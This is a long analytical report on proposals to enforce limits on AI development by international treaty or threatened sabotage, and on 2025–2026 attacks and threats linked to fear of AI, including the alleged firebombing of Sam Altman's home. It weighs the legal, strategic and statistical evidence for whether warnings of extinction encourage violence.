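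A critic on the same forum imagined Uganda developing an AI to cure a disease at home. In this scenario, outsiders with whom Uganda had signed no agreement would order it to stop, then bomb it if it refused. The objection is considerably weaker against the draft, which does not restrict medical research with narrow AI and lets inspectors authorise some specialised training runs. But the draft would still forbid Uganda to train a large general-purpose model that might do the job better, and others would decide which kinds of model were safe.

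Domestic law also binds people who never agreed to it, but citizens of a decent state can vote and appeal to a court. A small country outside MIRI's coalition would have no seat on the Council and no right to a hearing before a strike. It could predict and avoid the force, which satisfies Yudkowsky's test, but it could still reasonably say that two powerful countries had imposed their will on it.

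### What international law permits

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force to maintain or restore peace.

MIRI's draft relies on Article 51, arguing that threats from superintelligence are so large and so fast that self-defence may require states to act first. Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite a standard from the 1840s, when the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote to Britain about its destruction of the steamer *Caroline*. Webster said that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

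A data centre under construction would rarely meet Webster's standard, which requires an imminent attack. Its owners are not planning to attack anyone, and the harm that MIRI fears would come from a machine that doesn't yet exist. Article XII requires the target to be at work or about to begin, but this shows only that development is imminent, not that an attack is. Most international lawyers reject force against more distant dangers, because nearly every state can describe a rival's weapons programme as one. MIRI could argue that waiting for an attack by a superintelligence means waiting too long, but that is an argument for changing the law, and it depends on governments accepting MIRI's estimate of the danger.

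The members could not settle among themselves whether such force is lawful. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Members promise in the draft not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty. The Charter's prohibition on force also covers threats. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if using force would be illegal, so would declaring a readiness to use it, which means a deterrent could be unlawful even if it worked and force was never used.

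The Security Council offers a better legal route. Every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions, so it could impose limits on a country that never signed an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions it imposed after a nuclear test in 2006 on North Korea, which had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution, so the Council would almost certainly not act against Russia, though it might against North Korea. MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps before force, but doesn't say that a refusal would rule out force.

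### Osirak and later strikes

Israel said it had acted in self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. As a legal precedent, the strike counts against Yudkowsky's proposal, because the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Israel had acted on its own authority and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iraq was a member and accepted international inspections.

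Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows that a state can destroy a single facility without starting a general war. One forum member cited it alongside Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, which also did not lead to war. Historians still argue over whether the 1981 strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the programme into secrecy.

Scher and colleagues omit Osirak and cite later cases: Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly damaged Iran's centrifuges; the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025; and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states sometimes sabotage or bomb a programme they fear, but not that doing so is lawful. Governments disputed the legality of both bombing campaigns.

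### Could enforcement start a nuclear war?

None of the targets in these cases had nuclear weapons. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined what would happen if one did: Xi Jinping gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research or face airstrikes on its data centres. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1 percent, because giving in would invite further ultimatums. It would more likely speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or attack, and the danger from AI would be no smaller. The critic accepted that a treaty among many countries differs from a lone ultimatum, but thought the same impasse would arise if any nuclear power stayed out.

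Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea, which he credits with about fifty warheads, would use them in reply to a conventional strike, because it would not survive the consequences. He thinks the other powers should act even if they can't be sure of this. MIRI would rather avoid the confrontation by keeping chips away from holdouts. This is more reassuring, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The draft treaty restricts research partly for this reason, but a country outside it could continue the research and then need only smaller clusters, which are easier to hide.

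The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, including sanctions and cutting off a country's chips. MIRI's draft puts such measures before force, so this criticism mostly supports the draft's order of steps. It is harder to answer the critic's argument that a hostile AI could provoke the great powers into fighting by planting false evidence of a secret cluster. False claims about Iraqi weapons similarly preceded the 2003 war. The draft requires members to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection, but countries outside the treaty have no such duty. States would therefore have the least chance to check the evidence in the cases where a strike was most likely to start a war.

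### Deterrence by sabotage, without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect force to restrain AI even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They reason that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence faces disaster either way. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the threatened state to sabotage the project, and a rival that foresees this to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

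They rank the possible responses on an escalation ladder: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary". To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

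*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. It also says that states will break their treaties without the threat of force. Yudkowsky agrees with that claim, and MIRI's draft treaty is meant to provide both the verification and the threat.

| | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
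|---|---|---|
| What prompts action | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence | A rival's belief that a project poses an unacceptable risk |
| Who may act | Any member state | Any state able to do so |
| Before physical force | Sanctions and diplomacy, except in emergencies | Spying, covert sabotage, cyberattacks |
| Openness | A public statement of purpose and targets | A known ladder, though some of the sabotage is secret |
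| Review | The Executive Council, afterwards | None |

The treaty does better on Yudkowsky's test, because a government under MIRI's draft could look up the limits on training and stay below them. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a government would have to guess what its most nervous rival would tolerate, and it might never learn who had sabotaged it. They can reply that their system needs no lengthy negotiation and that a treaty offers no protection if nobody signs it.

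Critics doubt that deterrence through threatened sabotage would stay stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as a possible default, but argues that it holds only if each side can see what the other is building and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that companies and states may learn to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missiles, without the lesser steps that were supposed to make war unnecessary.

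### Why the paper caused less outrage than the article

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses attacks on data centres in more detail than the TIME article did, but its authors don't seem to have faced the same accusation of calling for violence. Nobody has measured the two reactions, so explanations for the difference come from people who watched both.

In an online discussion of the paper, a participant from the Washington policy world was puzzled that anyone considered the subject taboo. The participant said people in that world would consider it a blunder to call AI a major threat to national security and then rule out military force. Another participant replied that people working on AI risk had seen Yudkowsky mocked and learned to keep quiet. Some had said his mention of airstrikes was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy.

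A third participant attributed the difference to the writing. Besides leaving out the steps before a strike, Yudkowsky had said little about how countries would reach an agreement or detect cheating, so a neutral reader could not tell whether he understood how much he was asking. He was also addressing people who had never thought of AI as a threat to national security. By 2025 more of them saw it as one, and worries about AI had become common enough that one person's wording no longer reflected on everyone who shared those worries.

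Yudkowsky wanted the United States to shut down its own leading industry and accept some risk of war for the sake of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues would let it keep the industry, and they describe rival states protecting themselves, which is how people in foreign policy usually talk about force. They mostly write that states "will" act, which sounds less violent than Yudkowsky telling governments to "be willing" to act, because it is a forecast rather than an instruction. But they also recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects by cyberattack. Under Alioto's definition, which includes even calls for justified force, that recommendation is at least close to a call for violence. The sabotage would not require a treaty, public warning or review.

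## What threats and attacks have been linked to fear of AI?

At least five threats or attacks reported in the United States between November 2025 and July 2026 have been linked to hostility toward AI or the people who build it. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home is the only one in which prosecutors have both charged a man and quoted writings of his that apparently discuss human extinction. The evidence in the other cases is weaker or suggests a different grievance. Some writers also include the earlier and much deadlier series of killings linked to a group called the Zizians.

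| Case | What happened or allegedly happened | Legal position | Link to fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Kirchner, November 2025 | Assault on a fellow organiser; threats to OpenAI staff | Allegations, untested in court | He campaigned on it, but the assault was reportedly over money |
| Indianapolis, April 2026 | Shots at a councillor's front door | Attackers unnamed in reports that month | None known; a note opposed data centres |
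| Altman's home and OpenAI's offices, 10 April 2026 | A fire at a gate; an attempt to break in | State and federal charges; not guilty plea to the state charges | Writings on "our impending extinction" |
| Near Altman's home, 12 April 2026 | Gunfire | No proven connection with AI | None known |
| Anthropic, reported July 2026 | Threats to staff | No proven connection with extinction fears | Unclear |
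| "Zizian" killings, 2022 to 2025 | Six deaths | Murder charges in some of the cases | Members had worried about AI, but the victims had no part in it |

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Most of what the public knows about Kirchner's last days with Stop AI comes from the group itself, which he co-founded. In a statement around the time of the lockdown, Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. It said he had also renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group blocked his access to the money, expelled him and warned the police.

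According to the same statement, Kirchner met other members later on the day of the assault, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. If this is accurate, he admitted the assault only to colleagues, who are also the ones reporting it. They stayed in touch with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November. The next morning they found his home in Oakland unlocked and empty, and OpenAI locked down its offices that day.

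The accounts of the threat differ. The callers reported a threat to kill, and reporters heard a claim on police radio that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it had not believed that he had a weapon or any means of getting one. Both accounts could be honest, since people frightened for others may pass on a suspicion as fact, and a group may misjudge a friend. Neither account shows that he went to the offices that day.

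Friends were still looking for Kirchner in early December, and little has emerged since to clarify what he intended. After the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI said it removed both founders because they had made "provocative statements regarding violence", as Duffy reports for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*. That explanation doesn't cover the alleged assault, so it adds almost nothing to what is known about Kirchner's actions.

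Nobody doubts that Kirchner feared extinction, but the only act of violence anyone has accused him of was against another campaigner, in a quarrel over money. His fear of AI is relevant to the reported threats, but the evidence for those is weaker.

### The attack on Altman's home

The fullest official account of the events of 10 April 2026 is FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's sworn affidavit for an arrest warrant. In *Criminal Complaint*, Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a burning device at Altman's property in San Francisco before dawn and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. A little over an hour later, she writes, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Guards said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt at either place.

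Villalobos needed to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and she says she included only the facts she thought necessary to meet it. She provides surveillance images from both places but does not name Altman or OpenAI. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that Altman and OpenAI both confirmed they were the targets.

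San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the house. The state charges also include attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. They carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026).

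Federal prosecutors brought two narrower charges. Attempted destruction of property by fire or explosives carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to ten. The firearm charge refers to an incendiary device, which the relevant federal law counts as a firearm, and not to a gun that a housekeeper reportedly found two days later in a hotel room registered to the defendant.

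Several newspapers reported that the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism, but the federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said his office would do so only "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Neither of the federal charges is a terrorism offence. His office's press release says in its first sentence that Moreno-Gama threw the device, and near its end that the law presumes him innocent.

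On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best" because no one was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But attempted murder in California requires only an intention to kill and a direct step towards doing so, so a person can be guilty of it without touching anybody. Officials had not said by May whether Altman was at home. That information might help a jury judge what the attacker expected to happen, but Altman's absence would not by itself defeat the charge.

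### What Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote

The evidence of motive comes mainly from a document that police say they found on him. Villalobos describes it as having three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning" and written under his own name, the writer said he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman. He also wrote that if he was going to advocate that others kill, "then I must lead by example", and he listed executives and investors in AI companies. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

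The phrase "killed/attempted to kill" suggests that the writer wrote the text before he knew how the attack would end. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, it is strong evidence that he planned to kill Altman and that he connected the killing with human extinction. Villalobos says Moreno-Gama "appears" to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas the same day. A jury would still have to decide whether he wrote it and what his state of mind was.

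The affidavit gives only the title and a one-sentence summary of the section on extinction. It doesn't show which arguments persuaded him or whose they were, so readers can't use it to connect him with a particular book, article or group. It shows only that he apparently believed extinction was near and the heads of AI companies were responsible.

He had shown an interest in both AI risk and violence before April. Duffy reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. Stop AI said that he asked on its forum early in 2026 whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after hearing that it would. PauseAI told the Associated Press that he had joined its open forum about two years earlier and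 posted about 34 messages. It said that none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous", and that he had no role in the group.

These reports show that his interest in AI risk began long before the attack, but not when he began to think of killing anyone. Someone who asks about a forum's rules on violence could be planning it or could want to argue about it. Ward says her client had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger from AI. He may well have done so and later changed his mind.

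### The defence's account of a mental health crisis

Moreno-Gama's lawyers have attributed his actions to illness since his first court appearance. In April they spoke of "an acute mental health crisis". His parents said that he had recently begun to have mental health problems and had never harmed anybody. In May a judge granted Ward's request for an evaluation. By July, according to ABC7 San Francisco, she was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, a severe loss of contact with reality, and was now receiving treatment.

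The court heard in July that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, which lets California courts suspend a prosecution while the accused receives treatment, and may later lead to the charges being dismissed. A qualifying diagnosis does not mean a judge has found that illness caused the attack. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that his lawyers were seeking diversion in June, but Ward told reporters after the July hearing that they were not pursuing it for the time being.

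Prosecutors and the FBI describe the attack as planned and targeted. The journey from Texas and the document support that description, but they don't rule out psychosis, because people who are psychotic can plan and travel. Even if he was psychotic, fear of extinction could still have contributed to the attack. Delusions often draw on ideas already in circulation, and a sick person may act on a fear that healthy people have but don't act on. The diagnosis matters more for judging how responsible he was and how much anyone can infer from his case about healthy people with the same fear.

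At a July hearing, the court set his preliminary hearing for 19 August after he asked for more time. At a preliminary hearing, a California judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, not whether the defendant is guilty. The federal case is separate. As of the July hearing, no court had convicted him of anything, and he had been in custody since the day of the attack.

Police also thought he might have been coordinating with someone. Maxwell, citing records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, writes that they wanted to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is slight evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative could have made it without knowing of any plan.

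### Cases with another motive, or none known

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots through the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "no data centres". Gibson had supported a data centre project in his district. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* dates the shooting to 6 April, while Duffy puts it three days before the attack on Altman's home, which would be 7 April.

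The note is good evidence that the shooting was about data centres, but people oppose those for many reasons, including noise, electricity bills, water use and the loss of land. Someone who feared extinction might also oppose a data centre, but they would be unlikely to blame a local councillor who votes on planning for superintelligence. Without further evidence, the shooting counts as violence over AI in general, not over extinction.

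The gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April attracted attention because it came two days after the firebombing. Moreno-Gama was already in jail, so he can't have fired the shots. No public evidence establishes that whoever did was targeting Altman or had any view about AI. People who count it as a second attack by AI's opponents are inferring that from its location and timing.

The threats to Anthropic staff reported in July 2026 are hard to classify. The choice of victims suggests that the threats were related to the company's work, but people threaten companies over lost jobs, politics, copyright and private grudges, and some who do so are mentally ill. A threat belongs with the extinction cases only if the person who made it gave extinction as a reason or had written about it elsewhere.

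Vandals have also attacked robotaxis, delivery robots and, in 2025, Tesla cars and dealerships. Lubrano, the researcher on anti-technology extremism, connects the Tesla vandalism with the attacks of April 2026. The link is a general resentment of technology companies and their owners, since the Tesla vandals were responding to Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration. Lubrano also objects to calling such attackers lone wolves, because they are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". He may be right about what they read and discuss, but The Straits Times found no demonstrable ties between the attacks and no claim of allegiance to a shared organisation.

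### Do the "Zizian" killings belong here?

The Zizians were a small circle around a blogger who wrote under the name Ziz. Several came from the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area, a social and intellectual movement that Yudkowsky helped found and in which the danger from AI was a central concern. Ziz had moved to the Bay Area hoping to help make AI safe, but later fell out bitterly with the community's leading organisations, including MIRI. The circle developed its own doctrines about veganism, the two halves of the brain and never yielding to coercion.

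Reporters have linked the group to six deaths. In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, who shot one of them dead. A few weeks later, the parents of one of the group's associates were found killed in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed the landlord to death, and within days a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont after a traffic stop. Prosecutors have brought murder charges over the deaths of the landlord and the agent. They allege that the landlord's killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack.

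Sources differ about whether this is AI violence. Some describe the group as an AI doomsday cult because its members took their fear of AI, and some of their reasoning about threats, from a community that worried about extinction. Others focus on the victims and the alleged reasons for the killings, and see a dispute with a landlord, a family murder and a confrontation with police. None of the dead was building AI, and prosecutors have not alleged that anyone killed them to prevent extinction.

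The second classification suits a count of attacks motivated by fear of AI, so the Zizian killings don't belong in that count. It otherwise contains no known deaths, and including these six would make such attacks look lethal. The killings may still matter to a separate study of how an intense intellectual community affects troubled members.

### How much can so few cases show?

If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, at least one person has tried to kill somebody out of fear that AI will cause human extinction. That case alone would provide very little evidence about how often to expect such attacks.

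The rate of such attacks is very uncertain because there have been so few. If there was exactly one in the 40 months from the TIME article in March 2023 to July 2026, and attacks of this kind occur independently at a steady rate, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one attack every 130 years to about five every three years. Counting the threats attributed to Kirchner as a second case changes the range to between one every 14 years and about two a year. A publicised attack may also inspire imitators, in which case the rate is not steady and the uncertainty is even greater.

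The same numbers aren't enough to establish that attacks are becoming more common. Two cases in the six months from November 2025 to April 2026, after more than two years without any, could be the start of a trend or a coincidence. An executive at a security firm told The Straits Times that technology companies had recently been asking for more protection. The requests show that executives are worried, but one widely reported attack might well have worried them even if the danger had not changed.

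A researcher trying to find out whether people who fear extinction from AI are more violent than others would need to know how many people have that fear and how often comparable people without it attack someone. More than a hundred thousand people signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, but signing is a poor measure of fear, and many frightened people never sign anything. The researcher would also have to classify the motive in every case by the same rule. There are so few cases that reclassifying the Indianapolis shooting or the gunfire near Altman's home could reverse the result.

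## Does warning of extinction make violence more likely?

After the attack on Altman's home, several prominent people in technology and politics blamed those who warn that AI could kill everyone. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, went furthest. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, he called the attack, the Indianapolis shooting and the threats attributed to Kirchner "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". He thinks the ideology gained authority because well-credentialed researchers said everyone would die, newspapers ran the story to draw readers, and politicians found the fear useful for raising money and gaining influence. By his count, donors put more than $1 billion into a cause whose organisations would lose their funding if people stopped believing that AI could cause extinction. In his view, a 20-year-old who took all this literally could see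 firebombing a house as self-defence.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the pause groups' rhetoric was "out of control", had become worse over time and had always had the potential to cause violence, according to The Straits Times. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares.

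Weiss-Blatt makes a narrower argument, which allows that most listeners stay peaceful. She told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that extinction rhetoric "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". She had already explained why in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, after the lockdown at OpenAI. She argued that people who expect to die soon find it harder to cope with anything else and stop caring about ordinary consequences. Kirchner had told a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". His co-founder Reichstadter had written that if people treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger they posed, many would "have a bullet put through their head". In December 2024, before the lockdown, Weiss-Blatt had asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber",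 a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. "This is not fun and games," he added (Fortune, 2026). Wright quotes him linking the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers".

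Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making models reflect human values, publicly disagreed two days later. According to Duffy, he condemned the violence and acknowledged that a few bad actors might have encouraged it, but thought it harmful to lump all critics together as doomers and suggest they shouldn't express their concerns. Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's remarks in full. He said Lehane had accepted that people have legitimate reasons to question AI and wanted OpenAI to describe its benefits honestly.

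### Four claims in one accusation

Someone who says that warnings of extinction lead to violence may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The attackers cited extinction | Writings or statements that a court or a careful reporter has authenticated |
| They would not have acted without hearing about it | A detailed history of each attacker, or a comparison of similar people who did and did not hear the warning |
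| The people who spoke of it share the blame | A record of what they said and could foresee, and a moral argument about what speakers owe |
| They should speak differently even if the warning is true | Evidence that other wording would inform the public as well and push fewer people to extremes |

### Did the attackers cite extinction?

One suspect, Moreno-Gama, apparently believed that AI would probably cause human extinction. Besides the document that police say they found on him, Tan quotes an essay he posted online in January 2026 that called extinction by AI "nearly certain". *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack he also told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Jordyn Abrams, who writes on extremism, treats this belief as the mindset that led to the attack. If these writings are his,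 Weiss-Blatt is right that he was preoccupied with extinction rather than with jobs or the environment.

Tan's other two examples fit much less well, because the Indianapolis note mentioned only data centres and the assault attributed to Kirchner was reportedly over money.

Some of Tan's details also need correcting. He calls Moreno-Gama a member of PauseAI who held six "community roles" there, but PauseAI says he was never a formal member. On Discord, the chat service that hosts PauseAI's forum, a role is a label on a user's account that can mark anything from moderator status to personal interests. Tan doesn't say what the six labels were. He also quotes John Sherman, a spokesman for the Center for AI Safety, telling people to burn down AI laboratories, but leaves out that the center parted with Sherman when clips of the remark surfaced and that Sherman said he regretted it. Both facts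 appear in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

### Would they have acted without hearing the warning?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Krishnan blames, can't have started Moreno-Gama's fear, though it may have strengthened it. He joined PauseAI's forum about two years before the attack, well before the book came out in September 2025. Tan says that he recommended the book there four months before the attack.

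This rules out the influence of one book but not of the wider body of warnings, which he had been hearing for years from many people. He quite plausibly would never have thought of Altman as a target if nobody had ever said that AI might kill everyone. It is much harder to know whether he would then have hurt somebody else. His lawyers say he was psychotic, and he had talked about the killing of a health insurance executive, which had nothing to do with AI. Some people in a crisis fixate on whatever frightening idea they come across. In that case, the warning may determine who gets attacked without increasing the number of attacks. That still matters to Altman, but it limits what one can conclude about whether warnings increase violence in general.

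Comparing the belief that AI could cause extinction with the violence linked to it has to start with how many people hold the belief. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets these answers as terror, but people can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. The 17 percent alone would be about 45 million adults. Prosecutors have accused one man of trying to kill somebody in a case where the evidence of motive concerns extinction.

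Whether one attack amounts to a high rate depends on the size of the group it is divided by. Suppose, for illustration, that one American adult in ten million attempts a political killing in a typical year. One attack in the 40 months after the TIME article is 0.3 a year. In a group of 45 million, that is one attack a year for every 150 million people, so fear of extinction would have added very little to the violence expected from so many people anyway. But perhaps only 10,000 Americans care enough to join forums about AI risk. Among them, the rate would be one a year for every 33,000 people, or 300 times the assumed background rate.

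Neither result deserves much trust, because both rest on a single case. The poll also came after a surge of publicity, so fewer people may have held the belief in April. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that the warnings made anyone violent, since a forum about the end of the world may attract people who were already troubled.

No known study has asked the same people both how likely they think extinction by AI is and whether they support violence, though one may be under way. The closest research includes *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which covers what people on Reddit propose to do about AI. Harassment and pressure made up 1.1 percent of the actions in anti-AI communities, or 13 posts. Only five of these described something concrete, such as reporting AI-generated images as spam. The share was 7.5 percent in pro-AI communities, but most of those posts were complaints about harassment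 from the other side. The study did not measure how likely users thought extinction was, and much of the activity it records involves artists protecting their pictures from AI companies.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard, asking whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a separate poll in July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that it should. Researchers could adapt the paper's design to ask people about violence before and after they hear a warning of extinction.

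Survey questions about support for political violence are hard to ask well. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey by Ryan Kennedy, whose institute is at Ohio State University. He used AI to probe people's answers and found far fewer supporters of political violence than recent polls had reported. In one of those polls, 24 percent had said that violence is sometimes justified, but some of them may have been thinking of something like a war of independence.

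### What research on extremism adds

Abrams gives the critics some support by arguing that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and so are readier to support or commit extreme acts. Islamic State, for example, told followers that the end of days was near, which gave them a sense of urgency and an excuse to ignore ordinary morality. But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them attack anyone, so something else must be present for the belief to lead to violence. In Islamic State's case, the group recruited and trained killers and told them that God approved, and no pause group does anything like this.

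Other research suggests that violence against technology doesn't depend on fear of extinction. Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* describes hostility to technology as something found in very different ideologies. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, gives examples from the far right, where some killers have used a racist form of environmentalism to justify themselves, and from the German far left, where a group sabotaged a Tesla factory. She thinks AI is now turning this hostility into a worldview of its own. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence whose work she summarises, traces the grievances to changes in the economy, in the power of states and institutions, and in people's personal lives, and does not list extinction as a category.

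The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found some of the most threatening language in disputes about new data centres. The New Republic reports a Gallup poll in which the share of young Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent, while the share who felt excited fell from 36 to 22 percent. The magazine's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* links the wider backlash to a weak job market and rising bills as well as to executives' talk of doom. Optimistic talk may also do harm. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that people can become desperate when they hear that AI will disrupt their lives whatever they do.

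The people who cheered the attack also mostly seem to have come from outside the AI risk community. Duffy found one X user calling the attacker and Mangione "heroes", others calling the attack "justified", and a member of an anti-AI Reddit group predicting more such episodes if companies kept turning human life into a commodity. Transformer found that people who followed AI closely condemned the attack, while many others joked about it. Social media comments are a poor sample, but these seem to express resentment of billionaires more than fear of extinction, and they don't suggest that people who fear extinction more are more likely to approve of violence.

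Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, told CNN that it is "not unusual" for movements like this to produce a radical flank, meaning a fringe more extreme than the rest. His brief comment supports the critics only in part. It makes a violent fringe less surprising, as Weiss-Blatt would expect. But movements with quite different beliefs have produced one too, so the existence of a violent fringe in this movement doesn't show that talk of extinction is unusually dangerous.

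*You can't trust violence* offers another explanation. Its author, who reports phoning AI companies in 2025 to warn their security staff about Kirchner, has a hunch that movements usually turn violent because somebody violently represses their members, and only rarely because of their ideas. The author acknowledges an exception in the opponents of abortion who have bombed American clinics, saying that they were preventing the murder of unborn children.

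The exception is serious because the reasoning is so similar. In both cases, people believe that someone they can identify is causing, or is about to cause, an enormous number of deaths, and that the law permits it. American opponents of abortion had not suffered violent repression, and neither had Moreno-Gama. But tens of millions of Americans regard abortion as killing, and very few have ever attacked a clinic. This history therefore supports Weiss-Blatt's claim about vulnerable individuals much better than Tan's claim about where an ideology leads.

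Transformer compares AI with climate change. Activists have described global warming as a threat to human existence for decades, yet oil executives have faced fewer attacks than one would expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. This is good evidence that it does not reliably do so. But most climate campaigners describe harm spread over generations. Few say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within years, and someone who believes that has much less reason to be patient.

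### Do peaceful groups hold people back?

PauseAI answers the critics by arguing that frightened people need something to do. Fournes told CNN that the group exists to give them "a peaceful, democratic path", and he warned that much darker movements could arise if peaceful ones lost their influence. Transformer similarly argues that organising gives people a structured outlet for their anger. It also suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action.

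The two best-known cases don't neatly fit the argument that activist groups make violence less likely by giving frightened people an outlet. Kirchner had co-founded a group committed to nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama had spent time on the forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI, but having an outlet apparently wasn't enough. Still, people who join a group, write to a politician and calm down generally go unreported, so the argument could be right even though every publicised case seems to contradict it. Testing it would require comparing members with equally frightened people who never joined a group.

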